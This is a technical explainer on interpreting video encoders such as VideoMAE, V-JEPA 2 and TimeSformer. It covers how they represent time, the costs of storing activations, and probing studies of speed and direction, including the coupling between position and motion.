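# Interpreting Video Models: How Time Is Represented Inside Them and How to Study It

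## How a video model represents a clip

A video model is a neural network that takes in or produces moving images. Video models recognize actions, answer questions about footage, generate clips and help robots plan movements. Interpretability research on these models tries to work out what the numbers inside them stand for, such as whether some part of the network represents that a ball is moving left, or that a cup still exists after a hand covers it. Far more interpretability research deals with text and still images than with video. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to video's higher dimensionality and its complexity in time.

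Time makes interpreting video models different from interpreting image models. Researchers studying an image model ask which visible things its internal values track. A video model may also represent things that no single picture contains, such as speed, direction or the order of two events. It is hard to tell a network that represents these from one that only registers a series of pictures.

Most of the evidence concerns video encoders, networks that turn a clip into vectors (lists of numbers) but do not produce video or text. A separate component, such as a small classifier or a language model, takes those vectors as input.

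### From pixels to tokens

The base-sized VideoMAE, or VideoMAE-B, is a convenient encoder to follow step by step. Its input is 16 color frames, each 224 by 224 pixels. Because consecutive frames are nearly identical, *VideoMAE* (Tong, Song and colleagues, 2022) keeps only every second or every fourth frame of the original footage, depending on the dataset.

The model cuts the stack of frames into space-time patches (many papers call them tubelets), blocks that are 16 pixels wide, 16 pixels tall and two frames deep. Each pair of frames gives a 14 by 14 grid, or 196 patches, and 16 frames make 8 pairs, so the whole clip becomes 8 × 196 = 1,568 patches. Each patch contains 2 × 16 × 16 pixels with three color values each, or 1,536 numbers. A learned linear map turns these into a vector of 768 numbers, the patch's token. The model then has 8 time steps instead of 16, and any change between the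 two frames of a pair has to be encoded within individual tokens.

A patch's pixels do not show where in the clip it came from, so the model also needs position information. *Is Space-Time Attention All You Need for Video Understanding?* (Bertasius, Wang and Torresani, 2021) introduced TimeSformer, an earlier encoder that adds a learned vector for each combination of place and time. V-JEPA 2 (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) splits its vectors into three roughly equal segments and rotates them by amounts that depend on time, height and width.

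### Attention, layers and the residual stream

The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in VideoMAE-B. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and then a small network processes every token separately.

For attention, the layer computes three vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of token i's query with token j's key measures how relevant j is to i. A softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive weights adding up to one, converts these scores into weights:

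weight of j for i = softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √D)

where D is the length of the query and key vectors. Token i receives the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. In this way a token where a ball sits at step 5 can take in information from the token where the ball sat at step 4. Each layer runs several such computations, called heads, side by side.

Attention and the small network each compute an update and add it to the token's vector rather than overwriting it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and they can examine it at every depth. Joseph and colleagues, for example, read it after each layer to find where information about motion first becomes available.

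An activation is any value the model computes internally for a given input; here the word usually means the vector of one token at one layer. The grid keeps the same shape at every layer, so for one short clip VideoMAE-B produces 8 × 196 × 768 numbers per layer, or about 1.2 million, and storing them takes considerable space. After the first round of attention, the token at a given time step and place may contain information from anywhere in the clip, so its position in the grid identifies the patch it started from but not necessarily what it now represents.

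### Joint and divided attention

In VideoMAE and V-JEPA 2, every token can attend to every other token, across space and time at once. This is joint space-time attention, and the compute it needs grows quickly because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of tokens. Bertasius and colleagues therefore split each attention step in TimeSformer into two. A token first attends to the tokens at the same place in the other frames, then to the other tokens in its own frame.

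With N patches per frame and F frames, joint attention needs NF + 1 comparisons per patch (the extra one is for a special token that collects information for classification). Divided attention needs N + F + 2. For 8 frames of 196 patches, that is 1,569 comparisons against 206. When Bertasius and colleagues tested both, joint attention ran out of GPU memory once frames reached 448 pixels a side or clips reached 32 frames. Divided attention was also about one percentage point more accurate on both of their main test sets, which they attribute to its larger capacity (121 million parameters against 86 million).

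This difference matters for interpretation because it changes how information about motion can move between frames. Under joint attention, a token can attend directly to an object's earlier position. In TimeSformer, apart from the shared classification token, information moves between frames only in the temporal step, which connects each grid position only to the same position in other frames. Linking a moving object's old position to its new one therefore takes two attention steps, one through time and one through space. The temporal step also has its own weights, which makes it easier to isolate.

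### What training asks of each model

Tong and colleagues trained VideoMAE by hiding 90 to 95 percent of the patches and having a second network, which they later discarded, rebuild the missing pixels from the encoder's output. They hid the same positions at every time step, because otherwise the model could often copy a hidden patch from the next step, which looks nearly the same, and learn little about the scene.

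V-JEPA 2 also fills in hidden patches, but Assran and colleagues trained it to predict the vectors an encoder would compute for them instead of their pixels. The target vectors come from a copy of the encoder that processes the full clip and whose weights are a slow moving average of the original's. Using this copy, and not passing gradients back through it, keeps the encoder from collapsing to the same output for every input. They reasoned that predicting pixels makes a model spend effort on unpredictable details, such as the exact position of each blade of grass, when it should represent predictable things, such as a ball's trajectory.

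Bertasius and colleagues used a more conventional method to train TimeSformer. They started with a network already trained on still images, then trained it on videos with labeled actions. None of these three objectives explicitly requires a model to represent speed or direction, so experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

Studies of video encoders also tend to include, as a control, a network that cannot represent motion. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, trained an image encoder on 142 million unlabeled still images. Researchers run it on a clip one frame at a time, so each token depends only on its own frame. If a method for finding motion inside a model also finds it inside DINOv2, the method has produced a false positive. Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich (2026) use DINOv2 this way in *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test*.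 The control applies only to the encoder, because a classifier that receives DINOv2's output for all the frames can compare them. Li and colleagues point out that such systems do respectably on action recognition.

The shapes below are for the large version of V-JEPA 2, which Li and colleagues used. The model comes in several sizes, and this is not the largest.

| Model | Frames in | Frames per token | Token grid (time × height × width) | Numbers per token | Attention across frames |
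|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE-B | 16 | 2 | 8 × 14 × 14 | 768 | joint |
| V-JEPA 2 (large) | 16 | 2 | 8 × 16 × 16 | 1,024 | joint |
| TimeSformer | 8 | 1 | 8 × 14 × 14 | 768 | divided |
| DINOv2 (base) | 16, one at a time | 1 | 16 × 16 × 16 | 768 | none |

### Static features, temporal features and the coupling problem

A token's 768 numbers define a point in a 768-dimensional space. A feature is a direction w in that space, and its activation on a token r is the projection of r onto w, computed as the dot product w · r. Many interpretability researchers hope that some of these directions correspond to things a person can name.

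Li and colleagues distinguish static features, whose values can be worked out from one frame alone, from temporal features, whose values necessarily depend on more than one frame. "There is a ball in the upper left" is static, and "the ball is speeding up" is temporal. Because attention mixes frames, every activation in a video encoder is formally a function of the entire clip, so a feature counts as static if its activation reduces to a function of one frame. In clips where a lone ball moves over a plain background, this means that the activation at the ball's token equals some function g(x, y) of the ball's current position, whatever the ball did before or does next.

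Temporal features are hard to tell apart from static ones because motion always changes appearance. If a ball moves left from position x to position x − d, a model could represent this with a feature for leftward motion. It could also have one feature for "ball at x" and another for "ball at x − d", which become active one after the other. Neither of these two features represents motion, but together their activations track it, and a classifier that receives them in order can identify leftward motion with perfect accuracy. Li and colleagues call this the coupling problem and argue that any candidate temporal feature has a plausible alternative explanation in terms of static ones. Showing that a model handles motion well, or that speed can be recovered from its activations, is therefore not enough to show that it has temporal features. They address the problem with a formal statistical test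 that uses carefully balanced ball clips.

Each VideoMAE or V-JEPA 2 token covers two frames, so it can carry some information about motion before any attention has taken place. If the ball is at x₁ in the first frame of a patch and x₂ in the second, the difference x₂ − x₁ depends only on how the ball moved, not on where it started. The linear map that creates the token can subtract one frame's pixels from the other's. Li and colleagues count a feature that encodes the small displacement x₂ − x₁ as temporal. For the static case, they suggest fixing a convention, such as the ball's average position over the two frames.

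The trace covers only two sampled frames and a window 16 pixels wide, but because of it, a temporal feature in these two models does not by itself show that attention has compared different time steps. A temporal feature in TimeSformer does show this, because each token covers only one frame.

### Recurring datasets and methods

Something-Something v2 contains about 220,000 clips of hands doing things with objects, sorted into 174 action templates (Dokme and Vishwanath, 2026, *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*). A typical template is "Pushing [something] from left to right". Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues started the collection and, in *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense* (2017), defined its classes as caption templates in which "something" stands for whatever object appears, such as a shoe.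 Kinetics-400 has around 240,000 ten-second training clips in 400 classes of human action, and the setting in these clips often reveals the action.

Bertasius and colleagues removed all attention between frames from TimeSformer. Compared with divided attention, accuracy fell from 78.0 to 76.9 percent on Kinetics-400 and from 59.5 to 36.6 percent on Something-Something v2. A good Kinetics-400 score is therefore weak evidence that a model represents time at all. Even Something-Something v2 offers plenty of static clues, since 36.6 percent is far above chance for its 174 classes.

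Other datasets are less realistic but more controlled. IntPhys pairs physically possible videos with impossible ones, in which an object vanishes, changes shape or follows a discontinuous path. It is relevant to object permanence, the ability to keep representing an object while it is hidden. CLEVRER shows several objects interacting and includes questions about causes and about what would have happened if something had been different. Kubric is a simulator that researchers use to render their own clips. Joseph and colleagues and Li and colleagues each used it to make videos of a single moving ball, so they know the ball's exact position and velocity in every frame.

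Researchers study what a model computes on such clips mostly with probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions. A probe is a small model trained on frozen activations to read out a chosen property, such as the ball's speed. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that single entries are easier to interpret than the raw numbers. An intervention is a change made to activations or components while the model runs, to see what depends on them.

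## Choosing and storing activations

Before studying a video model's activations, researchers have to decide which clips, layers, and tokens to record, and how many bits to use per number. They can often keep everything for still images, but a full record for video soon outgrows the available disk, and most ways of shrinking it discard information about time. It helps to settle the research question first, because recovering discarded activations requires running the model again.

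### The size of a full recording

In 16-bit precision, one layer of VideoMAE-B activations takes 1,568 tokens × 768 numbers × 2 bytes, or about 2.4 MB, per clip. This is exactly the size of the clip's uncompressed pixels, because each patch holds 1,536 one-byte color values and each token holds 768 two-byte numbers. For 10,000 clips, one layer takes 24 GB and all 12 layers take 289 GB. Storing all 12 layers for the roughly 220,000 clips of Something-Something v2 takes about 6.4 TB.

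Activations from DINOv2, the image encoder used as a control, take more space than the video model's because DINOv2 never merges two frames into one token. A 16-frame clip produces 4,096 tokens, which take 6.3 MB per layer.

Longer clips produce even more activations to store. Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 mostly on 16-frame clips, but in a final phase they used 64 frames at four frames per second, or 16 seconds of video. At 256 by 256 pixels, such a clip gives 32 × 16 × 16 = 8,192 tokens. The large version of the model has 24 layers, and the largest has 40 layers and 1,408 numbers per token.

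| Model and input | Tokens per clip | One clip, one layer | 10,000 clips, one layer | 10,000 clips, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE-B, 16 frames | 1,568 | 2.4 MB | 24 GB | 289 GB |
| DINOv2 (base), 16 frames | 4,096 | 6.3 MB | 63 GB | 755 GB |
| V-JEPA 2 (large), 16 frames | 2,048 | 4.2 MB | 42 GB | 1.0 TB |
| V-JEPA 2 (large), 64 frames | 8,192 | 16.8 MB | 168 GB | 4.0 TB |
| V-JEPA 2 (largest), 64 frames | 8,192 | 23.1 MB | 231 GB | 9.2 TB |

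Using shorter clips saves space, but the model can be less accurate on them. Assran and colleagues tested a model trained on 64-frame clips and found that its average accuracy was up to 9.7 percentage points higher when it was given 64 frames instead of 16. Activations from 16-frame clips may therefore miss some of what the model computes when it performs best.

### Attention maps and patching

An attention map contains the weights that one head computes, one for every pair of tokens. In VideoMAE-B, each map has 1,568² weights, or about 2.5 million. The model has 12 layers of 12 heads, and all 144 maps take up about 708 MB per clip, compared with 29 MB for the residual stream at every layer. For an image of 196 tokens, the same 144 maps take up only 11 MB, because the clip has eight times as many tokens and so 64 times as many weights. The large V-JEPA 2 has 384 maps, which together take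 up about 52 GB for a 64-frame clip.

Researchers rarely need to store these attention maps. If they have saved the residual stream entering a layer, they can compute the queries and keys with the layer's fixed weights and recreate a single map when needed. TimeSformer's divided attention also takes much less space to record in full, at about 93 MB per clip. The temporal step accounts for less than 4 MB of that, excluding the classification token, so storing every attention weight that links one frame to another is practical.

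Computing time limits activation patching more than storage does. A researcher runs the model on one clip, such as a ball moving left, and saves the activations. The researcher then runs it on a clip of the ball moving right, replacing one token's vector at one layer with the saved one. If the output shifts toward "left", that vector carried relevant information. Trying every token at every layer of VideoMAE-B takes 1,568 × 12 = 18,816 runs for one pair of clips, compared with 196 × 12 = 2,352 for a pair of images. Each run also processes eight times as many tokens, so the total compute is at least 64 times as large. For 64-frame clips on the large V-JEPA 2, the same procedure takes 196,608 runs.

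Starting each run at the patched layer, from stored activations, saves a little over half the compute. Patching tokens in groups saves far more. Replacing all the tokens of one time step in each run takes 8 × 12 = 96 runs, but the result no longer shows where in the picture the information was. If the ball's path is known, replacing all the tokens along it takes one run per layer, but the result doesn't show which moment mattered. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Prisma*, an open toolkit for interpreting image and video models, point to attribution patching as a faster alternative. It uses gradients to estimate the effects of all the patches at once, so it makes sense to confirm the largest estimates with real patches.

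### Averaging over tokens

Averaging all the tokens of a clip into a single vector saves the most space. One layer then takes 1,536 bytes per clip, and all 12 layers for all of Something-Something v2 shrink from 6.4 TB to about 4 GB. The average is good enough for finding out roughly what a clip contains, but it discards the place and time of every token.

The loss is clearest in DINOv2, which handles frames separately. A clip and the same clip played backward give the same set of tokens and therefore the same average. If a clip of something being pushed left is the reverse of a clip of it being pushed right, no analysis of that average can distinguish them. A video encoder's average can differ between the two clips because its tokens depend on other frames, but the difference does not prove that the model compared frames. VideoMAE's tokens also contain information about their time step,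 so a feature for "ball on the left at step 1" would respond differently to the reversed clip without detecting motion.

Averaging activations within each time step reduces storage to eight vectors per clip, about 12 KB per layer, and preserves their order. However, a ball that fills one patch contributes only 1/196 of each average, so the background easily obscures small moving objects. Averaging each position over time keeps the spatial layout but loses the temporal order, and blurs the path of anything that moves.

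When a researcher knows where the object is, storing 12 KB per clip for each layer can be enough, without any averaging. Li and colleagues read only the token that contained the ball's center at each time step. For VideoMAE-B that is at most eight tokens per clip, so one layer's activations for all 3,000 of their videos take up about 37 MB instead of 7.2 GB. Their simulator supplies the ball's position, but natural video would need an object tracker. Reading only these tokens also misses any information that attention has moved to others, such as a trace of the ball left at an earlier position.

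### Sampling tokens and frames

Keeping a random tenth of the tokens cuts storage by a factor of ten and does little harm if the analysis treats each token separately, as standard SAE training does. But it badly weakens any measure that compares time steps. For example, Dokme and Vishwanath measure temporal coherence by lag-1 correlation, which compares a feature's value at one position with its value at the same position in the next time step. A VideoMAE-B clip has 7 × 196 = 1,372 such pairs. If each token has a 10 percent chance of being kept, both tokens in a pair are kept only 1 percent of the time, which leaves about 14 pairs.

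It is better to sample positions and keep all their time steps. Sampling 20 of the 196 positions gives 160 tokens, about as many as before, but these include 140 complete pairs. This method still assumes that a position shows roughly the same thing from one step to the next. When the camera moves or an object crosses several patches, the researcher also needs the surrounding tokens.

Dropping stored time steps after the model has run makes the record coarser and may miss a brief event, but the remaining activations still come from the full clip. Dropping frames before the model runs changes the activations themselves, because objects appear to jump further between frames. Merging or removing tokens inside the encoder to speed it up also changes the activations, since the researcher is then studying a modified model. The pretrained VideoMAE is a partial exception. Its training hid at least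 90 percent of positions, so running it on 20 visible positions is close to how it was trained, though it then receives no input from the hidden ones.

Even a full recording has only one activation for each two-frame patch, so Li and colleagues averaged the ball's speed and other motion values over each pair of frames before comparing those averages with the activations.

Storing activations from fewer steps saves space. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) gives an example from Stable Diffusion, an image generator that makes a picture by removing noise over many steps. Activations for 52,500 images took about 409 GiB at all 50 steps and 48 GiB at the six steps chosen for SAE training (a GiB is about 1.07 GB). These steps are stages in making one picture, not moments in a video, but in both cases storage grows in proportion to the number kept.

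### Keeping only some layers

Storing activations from three layers of VideoMAE-B instead of all 12 reduces storage from 289 GB to 72 GB and keeps the time axis intact. The risk is choosing the wrong layers. Many studies use the last layer, but when Li and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2, they classified 84 percent of the individual dimensions at a middle layer as temporal and only 29 percent at the last.

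The last layer can also mislead because some of its tokens may go unused. TimeSformer's classifier uses only the classification token from that layer, so the other tokens there cannot affect the predicted action. Li and colleagues therefore took the features for their TimeSformer interventions from the second-to-last layer.

Researchers who plan to compare layers should record them all in the same run. Dokme and Vishwanath extracted features from early, middle and late layers separately, so they caution against reading much into absolute differences between layers.

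### Storing activations or recomputing them

Researchers can recompute activations whenever the analysis needs them instead of storing them. *Llama Scope* (2024), which trained SAEs on a Llama language model, recomputed them because each token takes two bytes to store as text and about 8,000 as activations. The language model filled a buffer with activations, the SAE trained on them in random order, and the model refilled the buffer once half had been used. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a similar project on the Gemma 2 language models, stored everything on disk because that was more efficient than regenerating the data for every new SAE. It recommends recomputing when disk space is limited or disks are slow. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for a related kind of sparse network, supports both methods and also favors storage when training reuses the same activations several times.

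Video activations are normally reused too. Dokme and Vishwanath compared 29 SAE configurations on DINOv2, each trained for ten passes over 10,000 clips. Recomputing the activations on every pass would avoid storing 63 GB but require encoding 2.9 million clips instead of 10,000. If the activations are stored, reading speed becomes the constraint. Their standard SAE trains in about 30 minutes, so if training reads every token on every pass, the disk has to deliver about 350 MB per second. Many hard drives can't read that fast, and holding the whole set in memory is simpler.

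Tokens from the same video clip resemble each other, and an unshuffled batch of 4,096 VideoMAE-B tokens would come from only three or four clips. Shuffling individual tokens mixes more clips into each batch, but it also separates consecutive time steps, so a method that compares those steps has to shuffle whole clips instead.

A third option is to store a smaller set of activations and reuse it. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) fixed the total number of activations an SAE saw during training and varied how many were distinct. In 96 runs on Llama-3.1 8B, quality rose quickly with the number of distinct activations and then leveled off. With a dictionary of about 16,000 entries and 1.28 billion training examples, 20 million distinct activations came within 0.005 of the best explained variance (the share of variation in the activations that the SAE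 reproduces). Storage fell from 9.54 TiB to about 153 GiB. A dictionary eight times larger needed eight times as many distinct activations.

They describe the value of repetition with a formula. If U is the number of different activations and R the number of times each is repeated after its first use, the set is worth about

U × [1 + R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))]

fresh activations, where R\* sets how quickly repetition loses its value. In the simpler of their two fits R\* is 13.7. Ten passes (R = 9) are then worth about 7.6 passes of fresh data, and no amount of repetition makes a set worth more than about 15 times its size. The better fit lowers R\* by about 31 percent each time the dictionary doubles.

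These results come from single training runs on language models, and Koriagin and colleagues did not test video or training methods that compare tokens. Video probably needs more caution, because repeating the stored activations cannot add anything missing from them. If a kind of movement occurs in one clip out of 10,000, a random set of 4,000 clips, the number Li and colleagues used for their SAEs, has a 0.9999^4000, or 67 percent, chance of missing it. With 10,000 clips, the chance is still 37 percent. The 4,000 clips contain 6.3 million VideoMAE-B tokens, but many of those tokens show nearly the same thing. Under a fixed storage limit, storing a few positions from many clips should cover more kinds of movement than storing every position from a few clips.

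Recording activations again is also less of a problem than their size suggests. The Stable Diffusion study used about 11 GPU-hours to generate the images and extract the activations, and about 672 to train all the reported SAEs. A modest first recording is a reasonable risk if the clips and settings are documented so they can be recorded again.

### Storing only the active SAE entries

Once researchers have a trained SAE, they can store its output instead of the raw activations. Dokme and Vishwanath's SAEs have 6,144 dictionary entries, of which 64 are active for each token. Storing each active entry takes two bytes for its number and two for its value, so a token takes 256 bytes instead of the 1,536 needed for the raw activation. A VideoMAE-B clip then takes 0.4 MB per layer instead of 2.4 MB.

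Storing only the SAE's entries preserves the full grid of positions and time steps but loses part of each activation. Dokme and Vishwanath's standard SAE reproduces about 45 percent of the variance in DINOv2's tokens, and its entries flicker from frame to frame more than the raw activations do. With only the entries, a researcher could not tell whether the flicker came from the model or the SAE, or train a better SAE later. Keeping the raw activations for a subset of clips makes both possible.

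The saving also depends on how many entries are active. If each active entry takes four bytes, the saving disappears at 384 entries per token for a model with 768 values per token. Using Prisma, Joseph and colleagues found more than 500 active entries per patch in SAEs for the image encoder CLIP. Storing those entries would take more space than storing the raw activations.

### Precision and bookkeeping

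Sixteen bits are usually enough for storing activations but can be too few for training. Li and colleagues store activations in float16 and convert them to 32 bits on loading. When they trained SAEs directly in float16, training diverged and the values became NaN, the code for an invalid number. One plausible cause is that float16 cannot represent numbers above 65,504. A loss that sums squared errors over 768 values exceeds this limit once the typical error is a little over 9.

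Bfloat16, another 16-bit format, avoids the overflow because it covers nearly the same range as 32-bit numbers, but it is less precise. Near 10, float16 values are about 0.008 apart and bfloat16 values about 0.06 apart. This matters for studying time because many analyses subtract one time step from the next. If slow movement changes a large activation by 0.02 per step, bfloat16 may record no change and then a sudden jump. Comparing these differences in 16 and 32 bits on a few clips shows whether the format is precise enough.

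A more ordinary mistake is losing track of token positions. Software usually returns the tokens as one long list, and the researcher has to restore the grid of time, height and width. TimeSformer returns 1,568 patch tokens plus a classification token, and removing the wrong token shifts all the others by one place. The order of the list also varies. Some programs list all positions of the first time step before moving to the second, while others list all time steps of the first position before moving to the next. Removing the wrong token or assuming the wrong order produces no error message, and a scrambled time axis can make a model appear to ignore motion. To check the order, a researcher can change the pixels of a single patch and see which token changes before the first attention step.

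## Probing for speed, direction and acceleration

The quickest way to look for motion in stored activations is to train a simple probe on them, which takes minutes, and test it on new clips. Repeating this at every layer shows where the information becomes easy to read. A good score can have several causes, so much of the work is choosing clips and controls.

### Clips with known motion

Joseph and colleagues used Kubric to render clips of a sphere, seen from above, moving across a floor in a straight line for 16 frames, or two thirds of a second. The velocity set has 392 clips, covering 8 directions, 7 speeds from 1 to 7 meters per second, and 7 random starting positions for each combination. There is no friction, so the speed stays constant and one label describes the whole clip. The acceleration set has 280 clips, covering 5 accelerations in the same 8 directions, and in each clip the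 sphere starts at rest and is pushed by a constant force.

They ran the clips through three sizes of V-JEPA 2 (Large, Huge and Giant) and through VideoMAE-v2 Giant, a much larger successor to VideoMAE, and read the residual stream at every layer.

### The linear probe

For each clip and layer, they averaged all the tokens into one vector h and trained a linear probe:

f(h) = Wh + b

W contains the learned weights and b is a learned constant. To predict speed, W needs only one row, so the probe amounts to a single direction in activation space. The usual score is R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions explain. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average.

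Joseph and colleagues had their direction probe predict two outputs, the sine and cosine of the angle. A probe that predicted the angle itself would be penalized heavily for confusing 359 degrees with 1 degree, because the numbers differ by 358 even though the directions are only 2 degrees apart. The sine and cosine define a point on a circle of radius 1, where these two directions are only 0.035 apart. The two-argument arctangent converts the outputs back into an angle.

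V-JEPA 2 Large has 1,024 numbers per vector, and the velocity set has only 392 clips. With more weights than clips, a linear probe can fit its training labels perfectly even if they are random, so it has to be judged on held-out clips. Joseph and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation and kept related clips in the same fold. They also tried 20 combinations of learning rate and weight decay and kept the best. If the folds used to choose these settings also supply the final score, it will be slightly too high. A separate test set avoids this problem.

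### What an attentive probe adds

Averaging tokens loses information, so an attentive probe instead receives the individual tokens and learns how much weight to give each one. It can pick out the few tokens that contain the ball and, if it is large enough, relate early tokens to later ones.

In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of probe on the same frozen encoders. The linear probe and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small nonlinear network, received averaged tokens, while the attentive probe received every individual token. One test used Minimal Video Pairs, a benchmark of nearly identical clips with opposite answers, which they reduced to judging whether an event is physically plausible. A pair counts only if the probe gets both clips right, so guessing randomly on each clip would score 25 percent, and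 always giving both clips the same answer would score 0.

They also tested the probes on clips with shuffled frames and on clips that repeat a single frame. For V-JEPA 2, the percentages of correct pairs were:

| Probe | Intact clips | Shuffled frames | One frame repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 48.5 | 30.9 | 2.2 |
| MLP | 86.8 | 40.4 | 5.8 |
| Attentive | 94.0 | 64.4 | 21.5 |

A weak linear result therefore does not show that the information is missing. The attentive probe's high score is also ambiguous, because the probe may have computed the answer from the tokens itself. When Punzo and colleagues retrained it on random labels, its score fell to 8.8 percent, so the probe's flexibility alone does not explain the high score. But this control does not show how much of the comparison between frames the encoder did and how much the probe did.

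Punzo and colleagues shuffled the frames only at test time, so part of the drop in probe scores may come from testing the probes on activations unlike any they were trained on. Retraining the probes on shuffled clips would show how much they can decode without the correct frame order.

Attentive probes also need far more compute. For the largest V-JEPA 2.1, a later version of V-JEPA 2, tuning linear probes at four layers took 0.1 to 0.4 hours on one CPU machine, while tuning the attentive probes took 23 to 86 hours on an A100 GPU. A bigger attentive probe may add little, since Assran and colleagues gained only 1.0 to 1.4 percentage points on average in their video classification tests by using four layers in the probe instead of one.

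### Controls from other networks

Testing a probe on an image encoder shows how much the probe can do by itself. *V-JEPA-LM* (Kim, Kim and Choi, 2026) paired natural clips with half-speed versions and trained linear probes to tell them apart. On V-JEPA 2.1, the probes were right 81 to 85 percent of the time, depending on the encoder's size. On SigLIP, an image encoder that processes each frame separately, they were right 73.5 percent of the time, still well above the 50 percent expected by chance. The probes received each token's position, so they could compare frames even though SigLIP had not. V-JEPA 2.1 therefore can't be credited with all of the accuracy above 50 percent.

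Untrained networks and networks trained on the wrong thing are useful controls too. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026) tested a JEPA, the type of network V-JEPA 2 belongs to, on simulated fluids. Its controls included an untrained copy, a network trained only on single frames, and a JEPA trained on made-up dynamics. Two of these controls were never trained on real fluid dynamics, yet probes read fluid quantities from them as well as or better than from the main model. Joseph and colleagues mostly compare layers and tasks within each encoder, which cannot replace such controls.

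### The Physics Emergence Zone

Before turning to the ball clips, Joseph and colleagues trained probes to distinguish possible from impossible events in IntPhys. The matched clips differ only at a single breakpoint frame, so the probes gain little from color and texture. In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, accuracy stayed near 50 percent in the early layers, then jumped to 85 to 95 percent about a third of the way through the network. They call this the Physics Emergence Zone. In V-JEPA 2 Large, the transition comes at around layer 8 of 24.

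The jump appeared with both linear and attentive probes and for each kind of violation in IntPhys. VideoMAE-v2 Giant showed a similar transition. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) also reports the mid-depth rise in V-JEPA 2 Large, probed on IntPhys.

Many properties become easier to read in deeper layers, so Joseph and colleagues checked whether the jump was specific to time. Probes that distinguished shuffled from unshuffled clips showed a similar jump. Probes that counted objects in CLEVRER, classified actions in Something-Something v2 or classified still images from ImageNet did not. A probe can do these three tasks partly or entirely from single frames, so the results support a link between the zone and tracking events over time.

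Accuracy peaks in the middle third of the network and then declines toward the output, which is another reason not to probe only the last layer.

The rise and the decline reflect how easily a linear probe can read information from a layer, not how much information the layer contains. Each layer computes its output from the one before, so layer 8 cannot contain anything about the clip that was absent from the pixels. Joseph and colleagues saw the difference between readable and present information when they trained a new predictor network on the output of each layer and used its prediction errors to detect impossible events. The middle layers did best, but even layer 0, where the linear probe had failed, did well. The researchers think the predictor had learned to do the processing that layer 0 had not done.

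### Speed early, direction later

On the ball clips, Joseph and colleagues could read speed and the size of acceleration from the earliest layers, but direction became reliably readable only in the Physics Emergence Zone. The horizontal and vertical components of velocity, vₓ = r cos θ and v_y = r sin θ, depend on both speed r and direction θ, and they also showed a transition in the zone. Joseph and colleagues conclude that direction, more than speed, accounts for the change there.

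Layers before that point still contain some information about direction. Probes on averaged tokens predict it moderately well there. Joseph and colleagues also report that probes can predict the horizontal and vertical components of acceleration from early layers with a high R², which would be impossible without some information about direction, because the sign of each component depends on it.

Their probes on individual tokens show more clearly what changes. In early layers, signals about direction are tied to particular places in the frame, and no single token contains enough information to identify the direction reliably. Between layers 7 and 8 of V-JEPA 2 Large, single tokens all over the frame suddenly contain enough. Probes trained on one half of the frame also start to work on the other half. The encoder therefore seems to build up information about direction from weaker local signals,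 then spread it across the frame in a common format in this zone.

The same transition appeared with CLEVRER clips, but the probes performed much worse. R² for the velocity of individual objects stayed below about 0.35, compared with 0.97 for direction in the single-ball clips.

The ball clips limit what these results can show, because a ball that moves right tends to end up on the right. If the ball stays in view, the simulator settings imply that a linear readout of its position in the last frame would explain about 60 percent of the variation in the sine and cosine of its direction. Adding the starting position would raise this to 80 percent. An R² of 0.97 is higher than both, but the probe could still be relying on position, because a network can represent position with many separate features, which a linear probe can combine more flexibly. These clips lack the balancing that Li and colleagues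 used to deal with this coupling between position and direction.

In the acceleration clips, every ball starts at rest and moves for the same length of time, so its average speed is exactly proportional to its acceleration. A probe trained to predict the size of the acceleration could be using average speed or distance covered instead. Giving the balls different starting speeds would separate these possibilities.

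### The geometry of direction

Joseph and colleagues next looked at individual units in the small networks that process each token, at the end of the zone. For each unit at each position, they fitted the activation y to the ball's direction:

y = β₀ + β₁ cos θ + β₂ sin θ

The angle at which this curve peaks is the unit's preferred direction. At layer 8 of V-JEPA 2 Large, most units were strongly tuned to direction, and their preferred directions covered the full 360 degrees. At layer 0 the tuning was sporadic and disorganized. They describe the later pattern as a circular population code, in which many units with different preferred directions together represent the angle. They found no such circular code for speed.

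Position could produce some of this tuning. A unit that responds only to a ball at the right edge of the frame late in the clip would be most active for balls that moved right, and similar units at the other edges would cover the other directions. The disorganized tuning at layer 0 suggests that position isn't the full explanation, but only clips in which position doesn't predict direction could rule that out. Also, only 8 directions were tested, 45 degrees apart, so the smooth curve between them comes from the fitted formula.

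To find out whether the encoder uses direction to judge physical plausibility, Joseph and colleagues compared the subspaces spanned by the weights of the motion probes and the IntPhys probes. They measured the principal angles between these subspaces, where an angle of 0 degrees means that the subspaces share a direction and 90 degrees means that they are perpendicular. The average angles were 69 to 83 degrees, with direction somewhat closer to IntPhys than speed was.

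Large angles between subspaces are normal in high-dimensional spaces. A random subspace of k dimensions in a space of d dimensions captures on average a fraction k/d of any other subspace. At layer 8, the direction subspace has 136 of 1,024 dimensions, so the overlap expected by chance is 13.3 percent, and the measured overlap was 12.9 percent. The average angle falls to about 52 degrees in the last four layers, but the direction subspace has 400 dimensions there, so the measured overlap of 39 percent is also what would be expected by chance. The two sets of probes overlap no more than unrelated subspaces of the same size would.

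### Counting dimensions by removing them

To find the size of the direction subspace, the researcher trains a direction probe, removes the part of every activation that lies along the probe's weights, and trains a new probe on what remains. The researcher repeats this until the newest probe performs close to chance. If the rows of X are the activations and the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the probe's weights, each round replaces X with X − XQQᵀ.

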